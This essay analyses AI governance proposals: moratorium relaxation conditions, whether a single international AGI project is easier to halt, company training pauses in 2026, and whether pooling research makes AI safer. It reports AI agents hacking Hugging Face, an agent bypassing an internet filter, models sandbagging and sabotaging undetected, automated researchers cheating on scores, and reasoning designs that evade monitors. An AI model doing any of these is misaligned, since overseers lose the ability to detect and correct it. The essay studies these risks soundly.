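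The ozone agreements come closest to a useful precedent. When governments signed the Vienna Convention in 1985, they did not know what to restrict, so they committed to research. They agreed binding limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would reverse that order for AI, which changes much faster than the ozone layer. Governments would impose limits at once, then work out the conditions for relaxing them.

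### Conditions for relaxing a halt

Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to a compute threshold, while a few weaker but still capable countries remain outside. Governments would probably loosen such an agreement by raising the threshold in steps. Finke calls the trigger for a step a relaxation condition, and judges possible conditions by four standards:

- **Accuracy:** the condition reflects whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies or campaigners try to manipulate it.
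- **Preservation of sovereignty:** a government that changes its mind has a plausible way out.
- **Verifiability:** everyone can tell whether the condition has been met.
- **Precedent:** something similar has worked in an earlier treaty.

The list is in Finke's order of importance, which depends on how governments see AI. Finke assumes that they fear it about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they expect large economic gains from it. Strong fear makes governments more willing to give up some sovereignty, as they did when they admitted international nuclear inspectors. The expected gains make accuracy more valuable, because an inaccurate condition could keep safe and profitable AI off the market. Less fearful governments would presumably put sovereignty first.

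The table gives Finke's grades.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a permanent ban) | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
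| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

The grades are one researcher's judgement, and some are debatable. "Medium" seems too high for the accuracy of an incident count. A group that wanted to prolong the halt could cause incidents deliberately, and a few years without incidents from today's models would reveal little about stronger ones, as Finke acknowledges.

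Only progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's readiness for advanced AI, scores high on accuracy. But it is hard to define. Governments could appoint a council of experts and ask it, for example, how likely AI would be to cause human extinction over the next 25 years if development resumed. A government might, however, weigh the risks differently from the council, or be more or less cautious, and would then resent being bound by the council's answer.

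A narrower technical test would leave less room for argument, but developers might pass it without making AI safe. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had found methods that worked on all ten. If governments had agreed to relax a moratorium once a system withstood 3,000 hours of testing, they would have relaxed it too early.

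Other candidates include a mathematical proof that a system meets its safety requirements, and a complete account of the concepts a model uses to produce its outputs. Many developers regard proof as unattainable, and researchers have not agreed on what a complete account must contain. Finke recommends none of these tests and thinks none would be enough on its own.

Finke's final recommendation therefore leaves the conditions for relaxing the moratorium to be chosen later. The agreement would run for five years. At the start, governments would set up an organisation to propose the conditions, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The conditions would then need the parties' approval, which Finke expects would keep them from being too lax or too strict. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the moratorium by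 two years or end it.

Finke's proposal is weakest when governments disagree. Extending the halt also requires agreement, so without it the halt would apparently lapse. A government impatient to resume could refuse every proposed condition and then the extension. Finke suggests that a smaller group of signatories could decide if unanimity looked unlikely, but this would help only if the group excluded the impatient government. Under MIRI's draft, the halt would continue by default if the United States and China disagreed, and a government that had become convinced AI was safe could not resume without leaving the agreement. For anyone who thinks restarting too early could be irreversible, MIRI's default is safer, although governments would probably find Finke's easier to accept.

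### Leaving early

A government may want to leave before anyone has met the conditions. Finke would allow this after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has bought enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The signatories need to be free to resume before that country overtakes them. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but one frontier facility took only about four, so Finke chooses four. Four months would be fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements.

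The calculation assumes that reaching the limit takes about as much computing as one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is far lower. A thousand chips could reach it in under twelve days, and an outsider might fit them into a building it already had. Under MIRI's limit, Finke's reasoning implies a notice period much shorter than four months. Finke acknowledges that construction times could fall if the agreement restricted smaller data centres. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

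Finke's withdrawal clause is meant to let a signatory start building again in time to stay ahead. MIRI's is meant to keep a departing country from building superintelligence, so its draft requires 12 months' notice. During that year, the country would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Other members could still act against it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. Leaving the agreement would therefore not free a country from the moratorium, at least if the others were willing and able to enforce it.

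### Where the two proposals overlap

An exclusive project includes a moratorium on everyone else. MAGIC's suggested limit for outsiders, 10^24 FLOP, is the same as MIRI's limit for all developers, so a company like DeepSeek would have to stop training runs above that limit under either plan.

A moratorium could also end in an exclusive project. MIRI's draft lists a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting the halt. Finke calls this a necessary condition, but Scher and colleagues write only that the conditions "may include" it. Finke also assumes that developers outside the project would remain under the original limit. If they did, the last stage of MIRI's plan would look much like MAGIC.

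Creating the project would not settle when it was safe to build more capable models. Without competitors, its leaders could spend more on safety research, and governments could keep restricting it, but they would still need a test for when to proceed. MAGIC requires that a model be "provably safe", which is in effect an exit condition for a single laboratory.

If the moratorium could end only once the joint project was set up, it could also last longer for reasons unrelated to safety. Finke points out that a joint laboratory might become powerful compared with any one member, so governments might be reluctant to create it. If the agreement required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the moratorium in force by refusing to join.

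Miotti co-authored the MAGIC proposal in 2023 and advocated prohibiting superintelligence in 2026. The two positions are compatible because of MAGIC's requirement of proof. Supporters of an exclusive project and supporters of a moratorium could sign the same ban on everyone else, but they would still disagree about whether to let one site build more capable models now, while alignment remains unsolved.

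## Is a single project easier to stop?

Supporters of a single project have a reply to anyone who worries about letting one site continue: if the work goes badly, governments can shut it down. This seems almost obvious, because one order to one laboratory would do the work of ten. But a halt needs more than an order. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Halting one project takes fewer decisions than halting several developers.
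2. The people who make those decisions would see the warning signs in time.
3. They would have the physical means to halt the work.
4. They would be willing to use them.
5. Nobody outside the project would carry on.
6. Therefore a single project makes a halt more likely to come in time and to last.

Pooling research by itself guarantees only the first premise. The other premises depend on how the founders design the project, who runs it and what happens outside it.

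### How many decisions a halt needs

On LessWrong, Davidson and Hadshar concluded, with little confidence, that merging Western AGI projects into one would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power. A reader pointed out that a single project would be much easier to stop, since fewer people would need convincing, and one of the authors agreed. The reader also noted the main difficulty with this argument, that a government that closely regulated several projects could pause them all without merging any.

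Some invented numbers illustrate how much this difficulty matters. Suppose that five companies lead the field and that each has an 80% chance of stopping when it should, independently of the others. The chance that all five stop is 0.8^5, or 33%. A single project that replaced them would only need a better than 33% chance of stopping to make a complete halt more likely. Now suppose that the five stay separate but one law binds them all, and that the government has an 80% chance of invoking it. If the companies obey, the single project would need a better than 80% chance. A project with a 50% chance would therefore be more likely to stop than five unregulated companies, but less likely than five regulated ones.

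Real developers would not decide independently. An incident that alarmed one would probably alarm the others too, which would push the 33% up towards 80%. But each company might hesitate for fear of being the only one to stop, which could push the figure below 33%.

The 80% figure rests on all five companies answering to one government, but the leading developers are in two countries. If Washington and Beijing each had an independent 80% chance of halting their own companies, both would do so 64% of the time. A joint project that could be stopped only if both governments agreed would have the same 64% chance of stopping. If either government could stop it alone, the chance would be 96%, because the work would continue only if both failed to act. So the rule for calling a halt can matter more than the number of laboratories.

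Another reader of Davidson and Hadshar's post argued that regulation strict enough to control who may train which models is a form of centralisation. Davidson and Hadshar use the word only for a single project that does all the pre-training. Their narrower definition is useful here because a regulator could have the power to stop every developer without owning the models or employing the people who build them.

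### Whether the warnings arrive

A government gains little from being able to stop a dangerous training run if it cannot tell that the run is dangerous. A single project could help, since one leadership would receive all the test results. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a single government project could set one list of dangerous abilities that trigger a pause, without fearing that a less careful rival would gain from the pause. But Davidson and Hadshar argue that a merger would remove competitors, who have the expertise and the motive to expose one another's malpractice.

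Warnings can also get lost inside one organisation, as they did before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, the rubber seals in a booster rocket's joints. Since 1982, NASA had classed the seals as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After a seal failed on a flight in 1985, the manager of the booster project placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior managers who approved Challenger's final launch knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers, according to the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident.

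On the afternoon before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, learned that the temperature would be about 26°F (−3°C) at lift-off. That evening they took their concerns to NASA's rocket centre in Alabama, and Thiokol advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's management later reversed the advice, although the engineers still objected. An official at the centre testified that he chose not to raise the matter with the next level of management. The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the senior managers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

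The operators of the Chernobyl nuclear power station, where a reactor exploded three months later, also lacked vital information. An inquiry published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that the designers knew of the reactor's dangerous characteristics but did not tell the people who ran it. After a reactor of the same type had an accident near Leningrad in 1975, the authorities blamed a manufacturing defect. A Soviet commission realised that the design was the cause, but the managers of the other reactors never heard about it.

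Hastings-Woodhouse's proposals for an American project are meant to address failures like these. Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on the list. Urgent warnings would go to the president and the project's safety teams at the same time. This proposal is modelled on CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could take it to a panel outside their chain of command, and a representative could speak for them to keep them anonymous.

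At NASA, such a system might have got the engineers' objections past the officials who didn't pass them on. It would help less with tests that give false reassurance. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can tell when they are being tested and might deliberately perform badly to hide their abilities. A single project and separate companies would both face that problem, and a law could require every company to set up the same reporting channels. Pooling therefore makes this premise somewhat easier to satisfy, but only if the project replaces the outside scrutiny it removes.

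### The means to stop a run

Stopping a single training run is technically simple, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, and most of the delay would come from getting permission. Even so, designers of an off switch need to check that it works in the conditions where it would be used. At Chernobyl, inserting the control rods to shut down the reactor could initially increase its reactivity. Engineers had found the flaw and proposed several remedies years before the accident, but the chief designer did not make the technical changes.

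It is harder to settle who could halt training in an international project. Forethought's Intelsat for AGI, which would give the United States 52% of the votes, is a good test because its rules are unusually specific. The draft treaty does not list halting a training run among the major decisions that need two thirds of the votes, so a simple majority would presumably decide. The United States could then stop a run by itself, and the other members could not vote to stop one without its support, even if they all agreed.

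The project's responsible scaling policy, which would need two thirds of the votes to pass, might give the other members some protection. Companies use this term for rules about the safeguards a model needs before they develop it further, so the policy could require a halt when a model showed a dangerous ability. But the other members might have little say in writing it, because the United States would hold just over two thirds of the votes until more countries bought shares. Enforcing the project's agreements is a major decision. If these agreements include the scaling policy, the United States could always block enforcement, because everyone else together would have at most 48% of the votes.

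If major decisions also needed the support of six of the nine founders, as in Forethought's summary of the plan, any four founders could block the deployment of a finished model but not the training of the next one. Their control over the encrypted weights might be more useful. If the project had encrypted a run's saved copy so that unlocking it took six founders, four could keep the run from resuming after it stopped for any reason, though the majority could still start a new run from scratch.

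The kill switches would do far more than any of the votes to make the project easier to stop. Forethought does not specify whether one founding country's leader could use them alone. Suppose any of the nine leaders could, and each has a 20% chance of acting on a real danger. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 87%.

The same arithmetic shows why the United States might refuse. If each leader had a 2% chance per year of using the switches without good reason, perhaps to gain leverage in a trade dispute, the project would be shut down needlessly about once every six years. Under Forethought's milder version, founders could destroy only their own chips. If ownership matched location, the United States would still have half of the project's chips after the other eight founders had destroyed all of theirs. A training run planned for 100 days would then take about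 200, so the other founders could only delay it.

Security measures could also make a single project harder to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse would disconnect the data centres from outside networks to protect the weights, so they couldn't be switched off remotely. Even the president would have to send the order through a designated person inside the project. In an international version, a Japanese prime minister who wanted to shut down a data centre in Texas would need someone there to do it. The founders could avoid this by posting their own staff at every site, much as MIRI's draft would have American and Chinese inspectors approve training runs in person. The host government could still remove the staff by force, but everyone would notice.

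### Whether the people in charge would use them

The people in charge might see the danger and be able to stop the training run, but still let it continue. Davidson and Hadshar point out that if a government pooled research to beat China, slowing down at the crucial moment might be politically harder, even with a larger lead. If the project had spent public money on the largest training run in history, its leaders would also have to justify abandoning the run halfway through.

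In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI worry that the head of an international institute would see approving research as part of the job. To keep the world safe, that person might have to refuse thousands of proposals over several decades, while talented researchers promised a cure for cancer if the institute would relax. Yudkowsky and Soares think the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters show how such officials behave. By their account, both came after three delays, when a fourth would have been embarrassing. They conclude that "three delays seems to be the human limit", although they say they are less confident about institutions than about AI.

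The inquiry reports do not support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the Chernobyl operators had already aborted their safety test three times. According to the IAEA's inquiry, engineers at the station carried out tests of this kind in 1982, 1984 and 1985 to find out whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the reactor's pumps in an emergency. In 1982 it could not do so for long enough, so they modified the equipment and tried again. The inquiry concluded that the accident happened because the people who planned the 1986 test did not know how the reactor would behave under the conditions they had chosen. In a note, Yudkowsky and Soares add that the operators expected to be fired if they failed to run the test. That would be a much better example of the pressure they have in mind, but the page of the report they cite does not mention it.

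Challenger supports them better, though not in the way they suggest. NASA had already postponed the launch five times, by the count in The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger lingering guilt and lessons learned*, most recently the day before the accident because of high cross winds. So the senior managers were still willing to accept another delay when they could see the reason for it.

The pressure is easier to find lower in the hierarchy. When Thiokol first recommended waiting, NASA officials on the call pushed back hard and said the engineers could not prove the seals would fail. Brian Russell, who was a programme manager at Thiokol, still considers such proof an impossible standard. The people who felt the pressure were the ones who had heard the warning, and they did not pass it on to those who could have acted on it. A single AI project could fail in the same way, with leaders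 who are willing to stop but never receive the evidence that would have made them do so.

Two disasters are also weak evidence of how often organisations give in to pressure, because nobody investigates the launches that managers sensibly called off. The worry about momentum is reasonable, but there is no real evidence for a limit of three delays.

### Pause protocols

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes countering momentum by making the project easy to stop and hard to continue. Even the most junior member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately through a designated contact, who would be kept away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member might then have an hour to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams. If the threat seemed credible, the matter would go to the project's board and a senior government official within several more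 hours, and the board would make the final decision on whether to resume.

Factories such as Toyota's already work like this, letting anyone on the production line pull a cord to stop it if they suspect a problem with safety or quality. Giving everyone in an AI project the same power would make sabotage easier, as Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges, but requiring senior approval for longer pauses would limit the damage.

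Longer stops would come from checkpoints before each of four steps: pre-training, post-training, using a model internally and giving it access to new systems. At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. A supermajority of the board would then have to approve it. If the board could not agree, the work would stay stopped. On the call before the Challenger launch, by contrast, NASA officials expected the engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

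However, NASA's official procedure also put the burden of proof in the right place. Contractors had to certify in writing that each part was ready to fly, and several levels of management then reviewed the certificates. The reviews for Challenger's last flight produced several inches of paperwork, with no mention of the O-ring problem. A safety case could become a formality in the same way if its writers and reviewers both think their job is to get the model trained. Junior staff's power to stop a run is probably the more valuable half of the proposal, because it does not depend on managers sharing their concern.

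If the board applied the checkpoints strictly, it might have to stop the project almost at once. Hastings-Woodhouse believes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A project stopped this way would be in the same position as MAGIC without its proof of safety. A government that had founded a project to reach AGI before its rivals would have a strong incentive to loosen the rules or replace the board. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that the project might accept some risk of catastrophe if tests were inconclusive and it feared that an adversary would overtake it.

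### What outsiders would do during a halt

That fear would disappear only if nobody outside the project could continue developing AI. An exclusive project's ban on outside development would therefore have to hold during a halt, when countries would gain the most from breaking it. A country that kept training while the project was halted could catch up and then overtake it. If that country's spies had stolen the project's latest weights, it could start from where the project stopped.

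Under Intelsat for AGI, a long halt might weaken the ban. Outsiders who respect the limits are rewarded with profits and model access, and these rewards would grow as long as the models improved. If the project stopped for ten years, existing models would still earn money, but outsiders would have less to look forward to and more reason to build something better themselves. The project's members would then have to rely more on trade penalties and chip controls.

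### The company pauses of 2026

No international AI project exists, so nobody has tried to stop one. The nearest evidence on willingness to stop comes from companies, and in 2026 it was mixed.

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Supporters of an exclusive project can fairly cite this change, because a project with no competitors would always have that lead.

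Yet several months later both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for deployment, Axios reported in August. It also put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, one form of that training, on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's pause was narrower. The company announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

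OpenAI's September pause went further. After an agent in training bypassed a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, the company stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It set no date for resuming, saying only that it would wait until it was confident in its additional safeguards. Within days it had also shelved the October public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

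These episodes count against the strongest version of the argument from momentum. OpenAI stopped valuable work at least twice in about two months, even though it had rivals and the second stop was at least as embarrassing as the first. The episodes also suggest that written pledges don't reliably predict what a company will do. Anthropic paused some of its training six months after dropping its promise to pause, and in November it delayed its next model.

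However, most of these stops were partial, and the companies chose what to stop and when to start again. Withholding a model from the public does not prevent its developer from using it or training a better one. The stops also came late. OpenAI did not discover that its agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. With a much more capable system, a project might not get a second chance to respond.

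Pauses of a few weeks are more encouraging if a stop has to last months rather than decades. Forethought highly values pauses of a few months because it expects AI systems eventually to do most of the work on safety, so a few months at that stage would be worth far more than a few months now. Companies have already managed something close to a pause of that length. MIRI, however, expects that a halt might have to last decades, and twenty years is more than 170 times as long as Anthropic's six-week delay.

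Over twenty years, memory of the incident that prompted a halt would fade, and new leaders who had never agreed to the halt would take over. If the people in charge had a 95% chance of holding firm each year, they would have only a 36% chance of holding firm for all twenty. A moratorium would face the same yearly pressure, including from companies with idle chips. But under MIRI's draft, governments that did not build frontier AI themselves would decide when to lift the halt. In a stopped project, the organisation that decided whether to resume would also employ the people who most wanted to restart work.

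## Does pooling research make AI safer?

A project that is hard to stop could still be worth having if its work were safe enough. Supporters of pooling hope that it would weaken the race, give researchers time to slow down at the most dangerous stage, let them share what they learn about safety, and protect model weights from theft. It would also mean fewer separate attempts to build superintelligence. How much these benefits are worth depends on how hard alignment is. Pooling also brings new dangers, above all the power it would give to the people who run the project.

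### Less racing and more time

A developer with close rivals risks falling behind if it is careful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assume that racing means giving up some safety for a competitive advantage. Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, argued that competition makes it harder for companies to put safety first.

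GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, is an example. Reasoning models normally write out their intermediate steps in ordinary language, and developers read this "chain of thought" to catch misbehaviour. Part of Astra instead passes its working through the same block of layers several times without writing anything down in between (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*). Studies have found that such looped designs can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing. Hidden reasoning is also harder for rivals to copy by distillation. Competition therefore gives developers two reasons to choose a design that makes their models harder to supervise.

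OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the technique so that people could still follow the model's reasoning. Several safety experts were more worried that other companies would copy the technique and take it further. An exclusive project could forgo the savings without falling behind a competitor, although it might still want them to build more capable models on the same budget. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a forecasting group, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. Such a standard would bring much of the same benefit without a merger, as long as every leading company followed it.

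Competition can also make companies more careful. Davidson and Hadshar point out in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that rivals have reasons to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell which ones are safer. Merging a country's developers would probably weaken the race between them, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside a single project might still race one another and regulation could restrain companies that stayed separate.

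Forethought's case for an international project depends more on having time than on pooling research. AI systems would do most of the safety research during pauses, and they would not have to be perfectly aligned. Forethought's author thinks that if they were only about as capable as people, the project could control them or pay them, using incentives like those human workers face. Without competitors, the project could also ban particularly dangerous uses of AI and prioritize uses with less military or commercial value.

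A pooled project could apply one team's safety fix to every frontier model at once. Companies already share some of this work, and Anthropic has released its automated alignment research software for anyone to use. So the gain would come mainly from sharing what companies now keep secret.

### Five attempts or one

The number of attempts matters because one misaligned superintelligence might be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each attempt has a risk *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts ends in catastrophe is

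1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The table compares five separate attempts with one pooled attempt, using invented values of *p*.

| Risk of each attempt | Total risk, five attempts | Total risk, one attempt | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 1% | 4 |
| 10% | 41% | 10% | 31 |
| 33% | 86% | 33% | 53 |
| 95% | Nearly 100% | 95% | 5 |

Pooling helps most when each attempt has about a one in three chance of disaster. If attempts are very safe, pooling has little risk to remove. If they are almost certain to end in disaster, a single one is enough for a catastrophe. Even if each attempt had a 95% chance of disaster, one would be better than five if those were the only options, since the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be 5% rather than about one in three million. But making no attempt looks far better than taking a 95% risk.

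Real attempts would not be independent, because developers use similar methods and a flaw in those methods could affect all of them. Suppose a shared flaw has a 5% chance of ruining every attempt, and each attempt also has a separate risk of about 5.3%. Each attempt still has a 10% risk of failure in total, but the risk that at least one of five fails is 28%, rather than the 41% it would be if the attempts were independent. If the whole 10% came from the shared flaw, five attempts would be no riskier than one.

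The formula also assumes that aligned systems could not contain a misaligned one. If they could, having several developers might be an advantage. A single project that built five successive models, each with an independent 10% risk, would face the same 41% risk as five companies that built one each. Merging laboratories reduces this risk only if the merged project trains fewer dangerous models or takes more care over each one.

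### The alchemist argument

Yudkowsky and Soares think that more care would not be enough. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they compare an international AI project to a collaboration of alchemists. However many alchemists join, and however good a plan they agree on, they still cannot turn lead into gold. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

1. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence.
2. Bringing researchers together does not give them a method that none of them has.
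3. If anyone builds a superintelligence without such a method, everyone will die.
4. Therefore an international project that built superintelligence now would be as deadly as any other.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that international oversight makes a project safe, but a weaker one to someone who wants to pool research to gain time, because people who lack a method can sometimes find one. Physicists eventually learned to turn other metals into gold, in minute amounts, once they understood the atomic nucleus. Yudkowsky and Soares think that humanity should build smarter-than-human AI one day, but they recommend first researching how to enhance the intelligence of adult humans. They also agree that an international project would need a ban everywhere else to have enough time. They mainly doubt that its leaders would wait as long as the problem required.

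A little arithmetic shows how much depends on waiting. Suppose that building superintelligence carries a 95% risk without a reliable method of alignment and a 10% risk with one. If a single project has a 60% chance of finding the method in the time it gains, and goes ahead either way, its overall risk is

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 95% = 44%.

If the project has only a 5% chance of finding the method, the risk is 91%. A project that refused to build without the method would face a 6% risk in the first case, for as long as it kept refusing. With these numbers, the time gained by pooling reduces the risk, but being willing to wait reduces it more. MAGIC's standard of proof is meant to guarantee that willingness.

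### What researchers learned about alignment in 2026

Evidence can help settle whether the chance of finding a method is closer to 60% or 5%. The most encouraging results of 2026 are in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, who worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They used AI agents based on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to try to correct ten known failures in small open-weight models, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

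For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, look at its score and try again. The agents could not copy answers from a more capable model, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. They measured success by the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

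(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap to 1.0. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. These methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents did better on all seven failures the researchers worked on, and took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

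A smaller experiment came closer to the situation a pooled project would face. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. If methods like this kept working on much stronger models, a pause of a few months could produce a lot of safety research.

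This approach may not keep working, because the agents corrected failures that people already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that failures which first appear in frontier models may have no test. Some may appear only when an AI system works on a task for days, which makes every experiment slow. Alignment could then improve more slowly than ability, which is easier to measure. The check on general abilities would also often have missed a ten-point fall on a test, and the corrected models scored lower on following instructions in all ten cases.

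The automated researchers were also not fully trustworthy. A monitor found that they had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a lucky score. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts, but an AI that tried harder to cheat might evade the monitor. Anthropic found separately that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. This is a bad sign for any project that plans to rely on many agents.

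OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. But its reasoning is harder to monitor. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

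OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide what it was doing. It also found no sign that Astra conceals messages in ordinary text. Even so, the loss of monitorability makes the good results harder to trust, because monitors that miss misbehaviour would also raise few flags. Anthropic has already had a failure of this kind. After its models were involved in cybersecurity incidents, it acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

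Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that if fixes reliably keep working as models grow, that would be evidence that alignment is relatively easy. By that standard, Chen and colleagues' results are good news, though most of their models had only two to seven billion weights, a small fraction of a frontier model's. Developers are getting better at correcting the faults they can measure, but they cannot be sure that they have found the important ones. Alignment researchers, unlike the alchemists, are making some measurable progress, but the first premise of the alchemist argument still stands because nobody has shown that a method works on systems more capable than their testers.

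### Faster progress and faster rivals

Pooling also combines several companies' computing power, which could speed up AI development. Davidson and Hadshar say this might reduce racing, because a country with a larger lead can slow down later and still be ahead. But its rivals would probably respond.

Suppose American developers are 28 months from some dangerous level of AI ability and Chinese developers are 35 months away, an American lead of seven months. If pooling their research made the Americans 25% faster, they would arrive after about 22 months, and their lead would grow to more than a year. If China then pooled its own research and also became 25% faster, it would arrive after 28 months. The American lead would shrink to less than six months, and both countries would reach the dangerous level sooner than if neither had pooled its research.

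A merger might also slow the Americans down. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and China might try to delay it, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. Davidson and Hadshar do not know how these effects would balance, but their best guess is that a merger would intensify the race between the two countries. They accept that they could be wrong if China lacked the computing power to keep up. Chips are scarce for Chinese developers, so that possibility deserves some weight.

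### One prize for thieves

If five companies have equally capable models, thieves have five chances to steal one and can choose the worst-guarded. A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to spend on securing them, and it could draw on the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target. Davidson and Hadshar expect that it could provoke earlier and more serious attacks, leaving it less time to prepare. If it became large enough, it might also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies combined.

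Davidson and Hadshar conclude that pooling is more likely to keep model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has more resources than most attackers and a stronger motive. Stopping the less capable thieves would still reduce the number of groups that could misuse a dangerous model, but it would do less to protect the lead that the project needs in order to slow down. A government could get some of the same benefit by providing strong security to several companies, or requiring it of them. Davidson and Hadshar see no reason in principle why this would fail, but they note that they are not security experts.

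### Fewer approaches

A merger could leave researchers with fewer ideas to test. Singh cites a count of 29 independent AI laboratories that researchers founded over two years, with a combined $23 billion in funding. Small organisations are also trying unusual approaches to alignment. One company, Conjecture, has investigated a design that limits what a system can do and makes it reason in ways people can follow.

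Variety matters when nobody knows which approach will work. If each of five approaches had an independent 20% chance of solving alignment, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 67%. The same formula explains why five attempts at superintelligence would be so dangerous. More attempts are better in early research, where failures do little harm and one success is enough, but at the frontier one failure may be enough for a catastrophe. The best arrangement would therefore combine many lines of safety research with very few frontier training runs.

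An exclusive project could come fairly close to this. Hastings-Woodhouse would give each approach to alignment its own team and merge teams only if one direction looked particularly promising. Laboratories outside the project could also keep experimenting below the compute threshold. They would have much more room under Intelsat for AGI than under MAGIC, whose threshold is far lower.

Some results from Chen and colleagues suggest that variety matters less than it seems. Their agents usually settled on one technique for each failure, and 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own honest answers. Scores kept rising even as the range of ideas narrowed slightly. Giving five agents different starting ideas from human researchers did not help either. When Chen and colleagues accepted only novel methods, behavioural audit results improved for power-seeking but worsened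 for sycophancy. However, all of these problems had good tests and plenty of earlier research to draw on. Researchers have neither for superintelligence, so variety is likely to matter more there.

### Concentrated power

Davidson and Hadshar worry most that a single project would make a few people too powerful. It would have more resources than any one company has now. Competition currently pushes companies to sell better models to more people at lower prices. A monopoly could keep its best systems for itself, leaving everyone else with much weaker ones. The project would probably also work more closely with the government than several companies could, since they would all have to deal with the same president.

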